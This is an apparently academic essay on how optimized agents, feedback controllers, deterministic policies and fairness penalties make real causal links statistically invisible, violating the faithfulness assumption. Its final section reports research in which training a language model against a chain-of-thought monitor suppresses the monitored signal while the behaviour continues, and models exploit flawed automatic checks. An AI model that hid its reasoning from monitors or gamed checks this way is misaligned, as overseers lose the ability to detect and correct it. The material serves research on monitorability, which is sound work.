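He first asks what it means for a parameter to vary. Suppose several cities differ only in the number of police they employ, and better roads affect speeding differently in each. A graph of roads, speeding and deaths represents the average effect across all the cities. Adding the number of police as another cause of speeding gives an augmented graph, in which the effect of roads on speeding depends on the number of police. On his account, giving a parameter a probability distribution means treating it as a function of some variable in an augmented graph.

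Now suppose that one such variable sets the effect of the treatment on the mediator, and another sets the effects of the treatment and the mediator on the outcome. If the two variables are independent, any cancellation is a coincidence. If the parameters are coordinated, the variables must be dependent. By the Markov condition, either one then causes the other, they share a cause, or the analyst has conditioned on a common effect. In the first two cases, the mediator and the outcome have a common cause.

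Steel's city has a common cause of this kind. To decide how many police to hire, the planners must know how strongly roads and speeding affect deaths. Whatever determines those strengths influences deaths directly and speeding through the hiring decision. Causal inference normally assumes causal sufficiency, the condition that the graph includes every common cause of its variables. A graph with only roads, speeding and deaths fails this condition before the question of faithfulness arises.

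Conditioning on a common effect explains the biological examples. Running heats the body directly but also causes sweating, which cools it. Animals in which the two effects were badly matched tended not to survive. Survival therefore depends on both mechanisms, and a biologist who studies living animals has conditioned on it. The biologist sees a match between the mechanisms that would be absent among all the animals that ever existed. The missing assumption here is that the sample is free of selection bias.

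Adding the omitted variables removes the violation if they take more than one value. Suppose the population also includes cities whose planners did nothing. Better roads and deaths are then dependent, barring some further coincidence. They are still independent among cities that hired the right number of police, but this is not a violation, because faithfulness concerns only conditional independences that hold at every value of the conditioning variable.

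A violation in the augmented graph would therefore require the paths to cancel no matter what the planners decided. Weinberger calls this a necessary cancellation and thinks it is reasonable to assume there are none unless evidence suggests otherwise. The assumption can hold even if planners always succeed when they try, because they might not have tried. He connects the assumption with positivity, the requirement that the data contain every relevant combination of values.

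His reply covers only cancellation in a triangle. If the city works by trial and error, it lets deaths rise, hires some police, looks at the new figures and hires more if necessary. Deaths in the long run are then independent of road improvements. This also violates faithfulness, but in a different way, because the independence comes from a series of corrections, and the first year's deaths are still dependent on road improvements.

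Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, criticises his own earlier graphs for treating the planners' decision as a black box, without showing how it produced the balance. He now thinks that policymakers more often watch an outcome and respond to it, as a thermostat does, and that the traditional defences of faithfulness do not apply to such systems. But the decision process is easier to describe for a trained agent that acts on X directly. In the model above, it consists of the loss and the rule k = b/(1 + c).

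### When the optimizer's setting never varies

Weinberger's reply works best when the data include systems that nobody optimized. Let b = 1, and suppose 90% of the observations come from trained agents whose responses cancel X's effect exactly, while the other 10% come from untrained agents with k = 0. X and Y are then dependent in the pooled data, and an analyst needs about 860 observations to detect the dependence. If only 1% of the observations come from untrained agents, the analyst needs about 79,000. An analyst who knows which agents are untrained can test them separately, which takes only about 15 observations of those agents.

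An outside analyst of a deployed model usually has no such data, because every observation comes from the one set of parameters that a single training run produced. The optimizer's setting is then constant, which weakens a crucial step in Weinberger's argument. A variable with only one value cannot make two others vary together, so leaving it out does not confound them. Causal sufficiency therefore no longer requires the analyst to include it for this population, and the smaller graph, with its cancelling paths, adequately describes the system that produced the data. X and Y are independent in this population despite those paths, so faithfulness does fail.

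Weinberger grants that faithfulness fails in the original population but denies that this is the right population to model. His appeal to positivity still applies, since the developer could have trained the agent differently or not at all, and the data don't cover those alternatives. This shows that the data are inadequate, but it doesn't make it safer to infer from independence that there is no causal connection.

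A similar difficulty arises if a developer trains many models and releases only those with the steadiest outcomes. Release is then a common effect of the parameters, like survival in the biological case. Including the rejected models, which only the developer has, would restore the dependence.

Variation in the environment reveals the connection between X and Y only if the agent doesn't adapt to it. If b changes while k stays fixed, X and Y become dependent. But suppose the developer retrains the agent for each new environment and the loss doesn't penalise action. Given enough training data, k follows b in every environment, and X and Y are nearly independent both within each environment and in the pooled data. Collecting data from more environments would not reveal the connection. The relationship between b and k has to vary, and an experimenter can make it vary by changing the objective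 or by holding the policy fixed while the environment changes.

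## Feedback control and deterministic policies

Two paths cancel only if one coefficient matches the others, and an optimizer can match them only as accurately as its information about them allows. Some agents produce independence without such a match, by continually observing and correcting an outcome or by following a fixed rule under which the same state always leads to the same action.

### A controller that never senses the disturbance

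Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a controller with two equations:

rate of change of O = k(R − P)

P = O + D

P is the quantity under control, such as the temperature of a room, and R is its target. O is the controller's output, and D is everything else that affects P. The controller senses P but not D. While P is below R, O rises, and a larger gain k makes it rise faster. Engineers call this an integrating controller because its output adds up all past errors.

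Kennaway set the target to 0 and the gain to 100, let D vary smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second, and ran the system for 1,000 simulated seconds.

| Pair | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | each directly affects the other | 0.002 |
| P and D | D directly affects P | 0.043 |
| O and D | only through P | −0.999 |

Variables that are directly connected have correlations close to zero, while variables with no direct connection are almost perfectly correlated. Someone inferring the controller's input from these correlations would choose D, which the controller cannot sense, and rule out P, which it can.

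The first correlation is zero because P is proportional to the rate of change of O. A quantity that stays within bounds rises and falls through any level about equally often, so its value does not, on average, predict which way it is moving. Kennaway proves that the long-run correlation between such a quantity and its rate of change is zero, however D varies.

The other two correlations follow from the first. Since P = O + D and P is uncorrelated with O, the covariance of P and D equals the variance of P. Their correlation is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In the simulation, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, so the correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The correlation between O and D is −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999. Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length, but the 0.043 is a real dependence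 and a near-violation of faithfulness. Detecting it would take about 4,200 independent observations.

A single arrow can also produce zero correlation without a loop. In a capacitor, the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. An experimenter who varies the voltage controls the current completely, yet the two are uncorrelated. If the voltage varies at random and the experimenter takes readings far enough apart, the voltage and current readings show no relation of any kind.

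### Why the gain hardly matters

When D changes slowly compared with the controller's response time (1/k, here 0.01 seconds), P is roughly D's rate of change divided by k. Doubling the gain therefore halves the correlation between P and D to about 0.022, and halving the gain doubles it to about 0.086. The correlation between O and D stays close to −1, and the one between O and P stays at zero. The triangle is far more sensitive, since doubling a when b = −0.4, a = 0.5 and c = 0.8 changes the total effect from zero to 0.4.

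Kennaway finds that a delay between output and effect makes little difference either, provided the gain stays below about one divided by the delay. Above that, the system becomes unstable. The speed of the disturbance matters more. With a gain of 1, the controller can't keep up with a D that changes within a tenth of a second. O and P are still uncorrelated, but now O isn't correlated with D either.

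A discrete-time version shows how this fits with the measure-zero argument. Let D be constant, let O start at zero, and let the controller subtract ηP from its output at each step. Each step multiplies P by 1 − η, so after n steps the effect of D on P is (1 − η)ⁿ. For any finite n this is exactly zero only if η = 1, so the unfaithful values of η still have measure zero. But after 100 steps the effect is smaller than 0.01 for every η between about 0.045 and 1.955, which is more than 95% of the range in which the controller is stable. In a triangle where b ranges from −1 to 1, the total effect is that small for only about 1% of the values of b.

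Training is therefore much easier when the agent can observe the outcome repeatedly. An agent that acts only once has to learn how strongly X affects Y, and any error in its estimate remains in the outcome. An integrating controller doesn't need this estimate, because it only has to push Y in the right direction and a wide range of gains will work.

This result depends on integration. With a constant disturbance, an integrating controller's output can settle only when P equals R, whatever the gain. If the output is proportional to the current error, so that O = −kP, P settles at D/(1 + k), which leaves about 1% of the disturbance at a gain of 100. A penalty on the size of the action also leaves a remainder, as it does for an agent that acts once, but a penalty only on changes in the output would not, because holding the output steady would incur no penalty.

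### The Watt governor and the choice of time scale

Weinberger's 2023 paper on homeostasis examines an older controller, the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a spindle that has two weighted arms attached. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

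Suppose the engine's workload rises for a moment. The engine slows, the governor's arms drop, more steam enters and the engine recovers. An unbroken chain of causes leads from the workload at time 0 to the speed at time 100, and each variable in the chain depends on the one before it. But the two are uncorrelated, because the governor has restored the speed by then. No second causal path is needed to cancel the effect of the first.

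Weinberger concludes that the measure-zero argument does not apply to such systems. The discrete controller suggests a weaker conclusion, since its dependence never reaches zero in finite time. With a finite sample, however, the argument gives no reason to rely on faithfulness, because almost any working controller makes the dependence undetectable.

Weinberger thinks these failures are nonetheless harmless if the model matches the time scale of the data. A dynamic model describes the engine while it is recovering, when its speed depends on the recent change in workload. An equilibrium model describes the engine after it has settled and leaves out momentary changes. Faithfulness fails only if an analyst extends the dynamic model to a time when the engine has settled. On this view, switching on an oven isn't a cause of the long-run temperature of a room with a thermostat. Weinberger suggests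 that causal inference depends on such failures, because they let people ignore most short-lived influences.

The direction of a causal arrow can also depend on the time scale. From moment to moment, the engine's speed moves the arms. In equilibrium, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, and therefore the angle of the arms. That angle determines the engine's speed, because the arms can stay there only at one speed. A lasting change in workload therefore changes the engine's speed, so in this respect the governor resembles the proportional controller above.

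Weinberger's reply works for questions about where a system ends up, but it is less helpful for questions about what an agent responds to. Suppose an agent corrects errors within minutes and an analyst has only daily averages. A model of those averages may be accurate and still not show that the agent is holding something steady. This omission matters if a disturbance is too large for the agent to offset, because the outcome then starts to depend on the disturbance again.

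### Adaptation without a controller

In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) study systems in which a variable responds to a lasting change and then returns to its original value. They call this perfect adaptation, and call it robust if it does not depend on exact parameter values.

Their simplest example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone enlarges the drain, water flows out faster, the level falls, the pressure drops, and the outflow slows until it again equals the inflow. At equilibrium, the outflow therefore doesn't depend on the size of the drain, whatever the other constants are. The water level does depend on it, and is lower when the drain is larger.

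This happens because the water level changes at a rate proportional to inflow minus outflow, an expression that does not include the level itself. Once the level stops changing, this rate equation requires outflow to equal inflow but does not determine the level. Kennaway's controller has the same structure, since the rate of change of O depends on P and R but not on O.

Blom and Mooij therefore draw one graph for the system in motion and another for the system at equilibrium. If a path leads from an input to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly to that input. This inference itself requires that a path in the first graph produce at least a temporary response. They expect that to hold for almost all parameter values in a large class of systems, but they have not proved it.

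They also apply the idea to measurements of three proteins in human immune cells. According to biologists, RAF activates MEK, and MEK activates ERK. The data show no discernible dependence between MEK and ERK, yet a drug that inhibits MEK's activity lowers the level of active ERK. The drug also raises active RAF and MEK, which a model with feedback from ERK can explain but a simple chain from RAF to ERK can't. However, their feedback model doesn't predict that MEK and ERK are independent, so these data don't show that adaptation conceals the link between them. They use the model to show how causal discovery can go wrong, and don't present it as realistic. When they applied a simple discovery algorithm to equilibrium data simulated from the model, the output had MEK causing RAF, the reverse of the textbook direction.

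### Effects that change sign

A dependence can also disappear because a cause has opposite effects at different times. *When Dependence Disappears*, a 2026 philosophy paper, gives a toy example in which having more predators reduces prey growth while the prey population is collapsing and increases it while the population is recovering. If the system spends equal time in both phases, data pooled over a long period may show almost no relation between predator numbers and prey growth.

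The paper argues that this requires no fine-tuning because the balance comes from the way the system moves through its states, but this is only partly right. Suppose the effect of X on Y is +1 for a share q of the time and −1 otherwise. The average effect is 2q − 1, which is zero only if q is exactly one half, so cancellation still requires an exact equality, now between time shares instead of coefficients. The paper accepts that exact independence is rare and relies on near-independence instead. With q = 0.52, and with X and the noise in Y both having variance 1, the correlation is about 0.03, and detecting it takes nearly 10,000 observations, whereas an analyst who knew the phase would need fewer than 20.

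At q = 0.5, a normally distributed X still affects the spread of Y, as it did when the effect of an agent's action varied from case to case. If X can only be 1 or −1, the spread is constant too, and Y is fully independent of X.

Chaotic systems can remove dependence without any balance of this kind. *When Dependence Disappears* proves that in a strongly mixing system, one that gradually loses statistical memory of its starting state, a variable now and another variable later become arbitrarily close to independent as the time between them grows. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* gives the example of the baker's map, which repeatedly stretches a square to twice its width, cuts it in half and stacks the halves. If the starting point is chosen uniformly at random, whether it lies in the left or right half now is independent of which half it will occupy after any later step. The map is deterministic,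 though, and a tiny shift in the starting point eventually changes where the point ends up.

### When the state determines the action

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choosing the action with the highest long-run value in every state gives an optimal policy. A random mixture of actions can't have a higher value than the best action in it, so if one action is strictly best in each state, the optimal policy always takes it, and the action A is a function of the state S.

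Under a deterministic policy, the state S fixes the action A, so A is independent of the next state given S, even though A causes the next state. Every deterministic policy therefore violates faithfulness, however strong the effect of the action. Suppose a thermostat always turns on the heating when the room is at 17 degrees. The heating is never off at that temperature, so the data cannot show how the temperature would have changed without it.

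The measure-zero theorem for linear models requires some noise in every equation, so it does not cover deterministic policies. Optimization, however, tends to remove noise from a policy. An agent penalized for its actions does not cancel causal paths exactly, but when the optimal policy is deterministic, the optimum violates faithfulness.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows how deterministic relationships mislead the PC algorithm. In a chain X→Y→Z where Y is a function of X, the algorithm removes the edge between Y and Z because they are independent given X. It also removes the edge between X and Z because they are independent given Y, which leaves Z unconnected. If X is the state, Y the action and Z the next state, an agent that completely controls the next state appears to have no influence on it.

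Some reinforcement learning methods rely on the dependence that a deterministic policy removes. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes faithfulness and infers that a component of the action affects the reward if the two are dependent given the state and the other components. In data from a deterministic policy, no component would pass this test. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) gives a theorem for recovering the causal graph under an arbitrary policy, but it also assumes faithfulness, which rules out deterministic policies whenever the action has an effect.

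The environment can also be deterministic. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies how to identify which parts of the state cause an expert's actions when an agent learns by copying that expert. The previous state and action often completely determine a variable in the current state. A fixed goal, for example, has the same value at every step. Once the previous state and action are given, such a variable cannot vary, so it is independent of the expert's action even if the expert relies on it. For this reason, the paper describes faithfulness as "easily violated" in a Markov decision process.

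They test this in MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must build momentum to leave a valley. They add the previous action, which the expert ignores, to the state as a nuisance variable and estimate how much information each variable carries about the expert's current action.

| State variable | Information about the action (bits) | The same, given the previous state and action (bits) |
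|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Nuisance variable | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The nuisance variable looks almost as important as the stronger cause before conditioning, but all three variables look irrelevant after it. The nuisance variable is the previous action, which is part of what the last column conditions on, so its true value there is exactly zero. Its estimate of 0.027 is therefore entirely estimation error, and both causes score lower than that.

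### What exploration noise restores

An agent that sometimes departs from its best action provides the missing comparison. Many agents use a softmax policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/temperature). With two actions whose values differ by 1, the agent takes the worse one with probability

1/(1 + e^(1/temperature))

At a temperature of 0.1, this is 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about one step in 22,000. For the last column of the next table, we assume that switching the action shifts the next state by one standard deviation of its random variation.

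| Temperature | How often the agent takes the worse action | Visits to the state needed to detect the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 3.7 steps | about 50 |
| 0.2 | once in 150 steps | about 1,200 |
| 0.1 | once in 22,000 steps | about 173,000 |
| 0.05 | once in 485 million steps | about 3.8 billion |

A softmax policy never strictly violates faithfulness in this way, because both actions always have some probability. At low temperatures it nearly does, and data accumulate only as fast as the policy deviates from its more likely action. An analyst needs about eight such deviations for an effect of this size.

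A softmax policy also takes the worse of two actions least often when the gap in value between them is large. At a fixed temperature of 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 steps when the gap is 1, and about once in 150 when the gap is 0.5. The data therefore provide the least evidence about the choices with the highest stakes. By contrast, an agent that picks one of the two actions at random 5% of the time, and otherwise takes the better one, takes the worse one about once in 40 steps, however large the gap.

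Conditioning on only part of the state removes the independence but can introduce confounding. The action then varies among cases that look alike because of the part left out, which may also affect the next state directly. Exploration noise avoids this because it is unrelated to anything else in the state.

### Which trained agents have these properties

Trained controllers often hold an outcome nearly constant. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to control the height of the plasma in a fusion device. Without control, any vertical displacement grows exponentially. With the trained controller, the average error in seven representative experiments was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. A controller can therefore have a large causal effect on the plasma's position even though the position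 barely varies.

Exact adaptation seems harder to learn. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) describes lasting errors as an open problem for controllers trained by reinforcement learning and adds an integrator to the agent's output to remove them. Xing and colleagues also add an integral term outside the trained policy to correct for differences between the simulator and the real device.

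*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports a controller for small aircraft that learned integral action in simulation, but not in a form that worked in real flight. Several changes to the controller or its training all failed to eliminate the remaining error. In these cases, training alone produces a near-violation of faithfulness, and when adaptation is exact, it comes largely from a component that engineers added.

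A coding agent uses feedback when it runs a set of tests, fixes whatever fails and repeats until everything passes. The number of faults at the start is then almost unrelated to the final result, but closely related to the number of edits. Training doesn't have to balance any effects to produce this pattern, as long as the agent's corrections usually help and it has enough attempts.

Determinism depends partly on how developers run a model after training. If they switch off exploration, or always take a language model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word), the state fully determines the action. A language model's state is all the text so far, which rarely occurs twice, so an analyst has few cases with the same state to compare, even when the model samples tokens at random.

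Training often makes language models more deterministic too. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes entropy collapse, in which reinforcement learning makes a model nearly deterministic. (Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible next tokens.) The paper attributes the collapse partly to the reward and partly to clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can change the model. Limiting increases in the probability of successful outputs lowers entropy, while limiting decreases in the probability of unsuccessful ones raises it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the widely used algorithm GRPO causes collapse, while two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, tend to preserve entropy.

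*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If those figures are in nats, the usual unit, and each choice is between two tokens, the agent went from picking the less likely token about once in 20 choices to about once in 75. That is still far from deterministic, and an analyst with a few thousand comparable choices could detect a sizeable effect. But the entropy is an average, which can hide large differences between choices. Where the model is almost certain, the less likely token may never appear in the data.

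## Training a model to show no dependence on a monitored variable

Developers sometimes train a model's output to be independent of a monitored variable by measuring how strongly the output depends on that variable and penalising the dependence. In the earlier cases, independence was a by-product of controlling an outcome or removing noise from a policy. Most research on training for independence concerns fairness, where the monitored variable is a protected attribute such as sex or race. A common goal is demographic parity, meaning that the model's predictions have the same distribution in every group.

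Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, discuss a college where gender affects admission both directly and through the department an applicant chooses. They reason that if both routes are unfair, a prediction independent of gender contains none of the unfair influence. That inference assumes faithfulness, which training for independence can violate.

### A predictor and its adversary

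Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give an example with so few weights that the cancellation is easy to see. The protected variable r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v equals r plus noise, and u and w each equal v plus noise of their own. Every noise term has variance 1. The model sees r and u, and predicts whether w is positive. The routes from r to the model's output are:

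r → v → u → output

r → output

This is the triangle again, with r as X, u as M and the output as Y. The data fix the effect of r on u at 1, and training sets the other two coefficients.

Ordinary training produces a model that computes roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score s into a probability. The total effect of r on the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.7 = 1.4. Deleting r from the inputs would not remove the model's dependence on r, because u also carries information about r.

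Zhang and colleagues then add an adversary, a second model that sees only the output and learns to predict r from it. Each training step lowers the predictor's own error, leaves out any part of the change that would help the adversary, and adds a push that raises the adversary's error. The predictor becomes roughly

σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The total effect of r on the score is now 0.6 × 1 − 0.6 = 0. The output is fully independent of r, since u − r consists only of the two noise terms in v and u, but the direct effect of r is −0.6. With u = 0, the output is 65% when r = 0 and 50% when r = 1, compared with 50% and 67% for the ordinary model. The adversary has therefore reversed the direct effect of r instead of removing it.

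### Why training balances the paths

The model can't control the arrows from r to v and from v to u, so it can cut the indirect route only by ignoring u. To see what the model would lose by ignoring u, suppose we change the task slightly so that it predicts w itself, using a linear formula that minimises the average squared error.

| Predictor | Weight on u | Weight on r | Average squared error | Gap between the groups' average predictions |
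|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Direct route cut | 0.56 | 0 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| Routes balanced | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Both routes cut | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

Balancing adds 0.25 to the error and cutting both routes adds 0.75. Balancing adds less because subtracting r from u keeps the information in u about how v varies within each group, which is lost when u is ignored.

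Under exact parity, a non-linear predictor could not do better than the balanced one. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best predictor under this constraint moves both groups' predictions to a common distribution that lies between them. Here it raises every prediction by 0.5 when r = 0 and lowers it by 0.5 when r = 1, which gives the balanced predictor, 0.5(u − r) + 0.5. According to *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), the error that parity adds equals the unfairness of the unrestricted predictor. In this example, both equal the average squared shift, 0.25.

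The same thing happens in any linear model that sees a two-valued protected variable. Shifting each group's outputs by a constant closes the gap between the groups' averages with the least added error, and it changes only the intercept and the weight on the protected variable. The variable's direct effect is then equal and opposite to the combined effect of the other routes to the output, so it is zero only if those routes already cancel out.

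*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves a related theorem about linear models whose coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For each model, it finds the most accurate linear predictor with no gap between the groups' average predictions. The models for which this predictor has no direct effect, no indirect effect and no spurious effect (dependence through a common cause) form a set of measure zero. So when chance sets the population's coefficients and training removes the gap, the remaining effects almost always cancel instead of vanishing, which violates faithfulness. Measure-zero arguments are usually used to show that such violations are unlikely.

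The paper also tests three fairness methods on data about COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. All three substantially reduce the gap between racial groups but do not reliably bring the direct, indirect and spurious effects to zero.

If using inputs adds no penalty, balancing never gives a higher loss than cutting, because setting both weights to zero is itself one of the balanced solutions. Cutting can give a lower loss if each input the model uses adds a penalty κ. In the example, the balanced predictor then has a loss of 1.75 + 2κ, and the predictor that ignores both inputs has a loss of 2.25, so cutting gives the lower loss when κ exceeds 0.25. If the noise in v has variance 0.1 instead of 1, u adds little information beyond r, and cutting gives the lower loss once κ exceeds about 0.005.

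Hiding r from the model also forces a cut in this example, because the model can then reach parity only by giving u a weight of zero. Hiding r is less effective when other inputs reveal the group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result by Divol and Gaucher that the best fair predictor without access to the protected attribute implicitly infers it from the other features.

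A developer who wants to remove the routes can penalise each one separately. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) splits the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, and a penalty on the gap restricts only their sum. *Causal Fairness Analysis* shows that constraining each part separately removes all three, provided the assumed causal graph is right. Removing these effects reduces accuracy, and *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measures the loss as the increase in squared error from removing each one. In the example above, removing the direct effect adds 0.06 to the error, and then removing the indirect effect adds another 0.69.

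### How the strength of the penalty matters

So far the gap has been exactly zero, but most penalties only shrink it. Scale the monitored variable X to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let g be the covariance between X and the model's unpenalised prediction. Suppose that prediction is the best one available from the inputs, which include X, and that training now minimises

average squared error + μ × (covariance with X)²

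Lowering the covariance by d adds at least d² to the squared error, and subtracting dX from the prediction achieves this minimum. Training therefore chooses d to minimise

d² + μ(g − d)²

The solution is d = μg/(1 + μ), which leaves a covariance of

g/(1 + μ)

This remainder reaches zero only as μ grows without limit. It has the same form as the remainder left by the agent that was penalized by c for each action, with μ in place of 1/c.

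In the example with squared error, rescaling r to −1 and 1 gives g = 0.5. The next table shows the results as the penalty grows, with the direct effect still measured for a change in r from 0 to 1.

| Penalty μ | Covariance left | Direct effect of r | Observations needed to detect the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 24 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | about 70 |
| 10 | 0.045 | −0.41 | about 1,900 |
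| 100 | 0.0050 | −0.49 | about 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | −0.499 | about 16 million |

A penalty of 1 happens to remove the direct effect here. Any stronger penalty brings the effect back with the opposite sign, but the covariance keeps falling, so a developer who watched only the covariance would see steady improvement.

Generali Lince and colleagues derive a similar result for whole distributions of predictions. They add a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance between the two groups' predictions at matching percentiles. If the groups are equal in size and the model sees the protected attribute, their formulas imply that the penalty shrinks the gap at each percentile by a factor of 1 + 4λ.

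Squared penalties leave some dependence because, like the squared loss in the earlier model, they are almost flat near zero. A penalty of κ times the absolute covariance keeps the same slope as the covariance shrinks, so the remaining covariance is g − κ/2 when κ is below 2g and exactly zero once κ reaches 2g. Generali Lince and colleagues find comparable behaviour with a penalty based on total variation, which measures how much two distributions fail to overlap. The penalty makes some predictions match exactly and leaves others unchanged, and in their illustration the solution reaches exact parity once the penalty is large enough.

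Developers can also set a limit on the dependence instead of a penalty. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, work out the best predictor for two groups under squared error when the distance between their predictions may not exceed ε:

- A limit on the average gap across percentiles sets the small gaps to zero and reduces the others by a fixed amount.
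- A limit on the root-mean-square gap shrinks every gap by the same factor.
- A limit on the largest gap trims only the gaps that exceed ε.

If the original distance exceeds ε, the best predictor within the limit has a distance of exactly ε. A small positive ε therefore produces a near-violation of faithfulness, and ε = 0 produces an exact violation.

Adversarial training has no such closed formula. Zhang and colleagues prove that the output is independent of the protected variable if even the best possible adversary cannot predict that variable better than by guessing from the group sizes. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind their convergence result fail for most neural networks, and they describe the method as hard to get right.

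They also applied the method to census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The aim was to make predictions independent of sex among people in the same true income bracket. Without the adversary, the model wrongly predicted a high income for 2.5% of lower-earning women and 9.2% of lower-earning men. With it, the rates were 6.5% and 7.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the test set had only 4,831 lower-earning women and 7,604 lower-earning men. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 35,000 of each. The error rates don't show whether training removed the routes by which sex affects the prediction or made their effects cancel out.

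### A penalty removes only the dependence it measures

If X has a standard normal distribution, its covariance with X² is zero even though X determines X² completely. A covariance penalty of any strength would therefore leave an output equal to X² unchanged. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that an adversary that can learn only linear relationships guarantees only that no linear relationship remains.

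A full test of independence between two variables can also miss a dependence that involves a third. Suppose X is a fair coin, Z is a separate coin that lands on 1 with probability q, and

Y = X xor Z

The xor, or "exclusive or", equals 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Y therefore matches X when Z = 0 and is its opposite when Z = 1. As with the effect that changed sign over time, the two cases offset each other, and the correlation between X and Y is

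(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

At q = ½, the correlation between X and Y is zero and the two are independent. If q were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it would almost never equal ½, and the correlation would be within 0.01 of zero only 1% of the time.

Suppose training can adjust q and penalises the squared correlation, (1 − 2q)². The penalty is lowest at q = ½, so gradient descent with small enough steps moves q there from any starting point. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the correlation by 0.6, reducing it from 0.8 to below 0.005 in ten steps. If the task also imposes a cost equal to the squared distance from a different q, the correlation shrinks by a factor of 1 + 4μ but does not vanish.

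X and Z together still determine Y. At q = ½, setting X in a randomised trial would leave the overall distribution of Y unchanged, so the average total effect of X is zero, but it would change Y in every case where the new value of X differed from the old one. In the adversarially trained predictor, the total effect is zero in each case as well as on average, because if r changes and the noise stays the same, u changes by the same amount and the output doesn't change.

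*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2021) uses a noisy version of this example, in which a third, biased coin sometimes flips the result. Each pair of variables is independent, but X and Z together carry information about Y. Unlike the cancelling triangle, this violation is detectable, but only if the analyst has recorded Z. The pairwise independence suggests a graph with no arrows, but X and Y are dependent given Z, which such a graph rules out.

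*Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a hiring process with the same structure. A man with a high test score always gets an offer, and a man with a low score gets one half the time. For women, these chances are swapped. If half the men and half the women have high scores, three quarters of each group get offers. A penalty on the difference between those two rates would be zero, even though the applicant's sex changes the chance of an offer by 50 percentage points at either score.

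### Rewarding dependence instead

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that training a language model against a monitor can reduce the monitored signal while the behaviour it should reveal continues. They also tested the opposite approach, rewarding a dependence that monitoring needs.

The dependence is between a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and its output. The prompt influences both, and the reasoning influences the output, so the three form another triangle. The training rewards the mutual information between reasoning and output given the prompt, which measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the prompt. Because the model computes the output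 from the prompt and the reasoning, any dependence that remains with the prompt fixed reflects a causal effect of the reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues prove that reading a model's reasoning can raise a monitor's best possible accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the reasoning adds about the feature the monitor looks for. Raising accuracy by 20 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.02 nats.

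To estimate the reward, they sample 16 pieces of reasoning for each prompt. They divide the probability of an output given its own reasoning by its average probability across all 16, and take the logarithm of this ratio. If the output has probability 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.1 given each of the others, the ratio is about 5.6 and its logarithm about 1.7. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning precedes it, the reward is zero. They also divide the logarithm by the length of the output, so that long outputs gain no advantage.

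The experiments tested the method on models with about 7 billion parameters in three settings: writing code, solving mathematics problems and translating mathematical statements into a formal language. In each setting, the automatic check had a flaw that let a model earn reward without doing the task properly. A judge model scored how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

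| Setting | Task and monitor rewards | With the information reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Formal statements | 0.97 | 2.47 |

With the added reward, exploitation of the flaw disappeared in the code setting and never emerged in mathematics. In the formal setting, it decreased but did not disappear.

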